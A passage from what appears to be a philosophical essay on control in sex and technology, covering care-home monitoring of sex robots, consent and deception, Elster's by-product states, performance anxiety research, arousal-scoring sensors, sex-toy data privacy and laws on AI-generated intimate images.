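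That monitoring could easily become excessive. If a care home records the movements and sounds of a resident's robot, staff can discover an injury early, but they also get a detailed record of his sex life, which leaves him with less privacy than anyone else in the building. Limits on the robot's strength and an alarm cord beside the bed would prevent most injuries without anyone watching. For a resident who can't pull a cord, some monitoring may be worth the loss of privacy, but he or someone who speaks for him should decide that.

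Using a robot also doesn't settle whether the resident wants sex. Di Nucci says he has hardly discussed consent in the chapter and refers to his other work. If a woman had advanced dementia, the staff would have to judge from her face and movements whether she wanted the robot to continue, which is Levy's problem again.

Critics also worry about deception. BMJ's *Pride or shame?* (2020) presents the philosopher Nancy Jecker's defence of sex robots for older people with disabilities. It replies that a person can enjoy a robot as a robot, without believing that it is conscious. This works for a man with a spinal injury, but not for a widow with dementia who mistakes the robot for her husband. In *Commentary on Jecker*, Sorell sympathises with Jecker's conclusions but finds them too narrow, because disability or bad luck can also leave other people without sex.

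Sparrow accepts that needs like these might count in favour of building sex robots. A robot that looks like a machine could meet some of them while avoiding most of his objections. But Di Nucci also quotes a letter to *The Observer* from a man who visits prostitutes and wants more than an orgasm. He calls the women "patient, sympathetic and compassionate" and values "a brief, life-enhancing taste of physical affection". A robot could touch him gently, but it couldn't feel sympathy for him, and he would know that, though he might still prefer it to nothing.

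### States that trying prevents

It is hard to win someone's affection by controlling them. In *States that are Essentially by-products* (1981), the philosopher Jon Elster describes a wider class of states that can come about only as by-products of actions with other aims, because trying to bring them about prevents them. *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), the online edition of his book chapter on the same subject, gives spontaneity as an example. People can't make themselves spontaneous by planning to be. Elster calls attempts to bring about such states an "excess of will".

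Being wanted seems to be such a state. Suppose a man could set his girlfriend's desire for him with a dial. He would see every sign that she wanted him, but know he had chosen it himself. He can make her desire more likely by being kind and interesting, but he can't guarantee it without making it worthless to him, just as the man who set birthday reminders on his friends' phones couldn't find out who remembered. This follows from what he wants, so no experiment is needed to show it. A user who has set a companion chatbot's character to "adoring" is in the same position, unless he only wants the comfort of kind words, which he can have.

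Trying to become aroused may prevent arousal. In 1970 William Masters and Virginia Johnson, who pioneered the treatment of sexual problems, described "spectatoring", in which people watch their own performance during sex. A man checking his erection, or a woman checking how close she is to orgasm, stops noticing what was exciting. Rowland and van Lankveld (2019), in *Anxiety and Performance in Sex, Sport, and Stage*, add a physical explanation for men. An erection depends mainly on the parasympathetic nervous system, which is active when the body is at rest, but anxiety activates the sympathetic system, which prepares the body to fight or flee.

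*Exploring the Roles of Body Dissatisfaction, Cognitive Distraction, and Age* notes that the psychologist David Barlow developed the idea further in 1986. In his model, a man who expects to fail pays attention to the consequences of failing instead of to his partner. As his body tenses, he grows more anxious and his erection fades. He then expects to fail next time too and may begin to avoid sex. A man who expects things to go well keeps his attention on his partner and becomes more aroused at each stage. Rowland and van Lankveld point out that the model doesn't explain how the trouble starts, or why only some men develop it.

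They describe the anxious person as trying to "pursue" a response that would otherwise "ensue". This sounds just like Elster, but his "never" is too strong for arousal. People without sexual problems sometimes become more aroused when they are anxious. In an experiment that Barlow and his colleagues published in 1983, such men watched an erotic film and became more aroused when they expected an electric shock for not being aroused enough, even though the threat gave them a strong reason to try. Some researchers also suggest that moderate attention to oneself helps arousal and that only too much harms it.

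People can also bring about arousal on purpose by indirect means. A man can take sildenafil (Viagra), which helps him get an erection when something excites him. Masters and Johnson had couples touch each other without intercourse and without aiming at arousal, so that there was nothing to fail at. Modern treatment builds on their work and adds techniques such as mindfulness and help with distorted beliefs, according to *Remediation Strategies for Performance Anxiety across Sex, Sport and Stage*. These couples try to solve their problem by giving up the constant checking. In the terms Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio used for walkers and tennis players, they gain control by controlling less.

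### Devices that keep score

Suppose a company sells a sensor that measures heart rate and muscle contractions during sex and displays a score out of 100. This might be a harmless game for a relaxed couple. But Rowland and van Lankveld cite data in which roughly 5 to 25 per cent of men and women report anxiety about sex, which they think may be an underestimate. For these people, the display would encourage spectatoring and add the worry of scoring lower than the week before.

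The same sensor might help them if they looked at the results the next day. People with sexual problems tend to underestimate how aroused they are, so a woman who thinks her body didn't respond could learn that it did. She would have to treat the reading with care, because a physical response isn't desire, let alone consent. Nobody should be able to use it to tell her that she had wanted sex.

A toy could also use the readings to adjust itself without showing them to anyone, as the fully automatic insulin pump did for Nora. The user would then have less to check. But the toy needs a measurable goal, and if its makers choose speed, it may bring the user to orgasm sooner than she would like. She should be able to choose the goal or turn the adjustment off. Researchers could test whether seeing the readings helps by randomly assigning couples to see theirs during sex, the next day or never.

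Whoever holds the data a sex toy collects also has power over its user. In 2017 the Canadian company Standard Innovation agreed to pay about $3.75 million to settle a lawsuit in which customers accused it of collecting data on how they used its We-Vibe vibrators, including the intensity settings, without their consent. A toy that keeps its data on the device would give its user most of the benefits without this risk.

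### Control over one's own sexual image

The man who wanted a robot that looks like his colleague can now do something similar for almost nothing. With one of her holiday photos and an image generator, he can make a convincing nude picture of her in seconds. People who see it will take it for a picture of her, even though it reveals nothing about her real body and so arguably doesn't invade her privacy. Because he has too much control over her image, she has too little and can't decide what the picture shows or who sees it.

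According to the National Law Review, the European law that postponed the AI Act's duties for medical devices also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

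Removing a picture comes late, because many people may see it within two days and save copies that no platform can delete. Like a weapon after launch, the picture can't be called back, so it is better to exercise control beforehand. The company that runs an image generator can block requests to undress people in photographs. This doesn't stop a man who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, but the law can still punish him.

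Some people may want such pictures of themselves. An adult performer might license her likeness to a company. Her permission, like Mia's to Tom, should specify what kinds of pictures it covers and for how long. If she changes her mind, the company can stop making new pictures but can't retrieve the ones it has sold, and she should know this before she signs.

People could also have too much control over their own image. A general right to veto undressed pictures of oneself would let a president forbid a cartoon that shows him naked to mock his vanity. Legislators can protect people from fake nude photographs without giving him this power if they prohibit pictures that could be mistaken for photographs and allow obvious cartoons.
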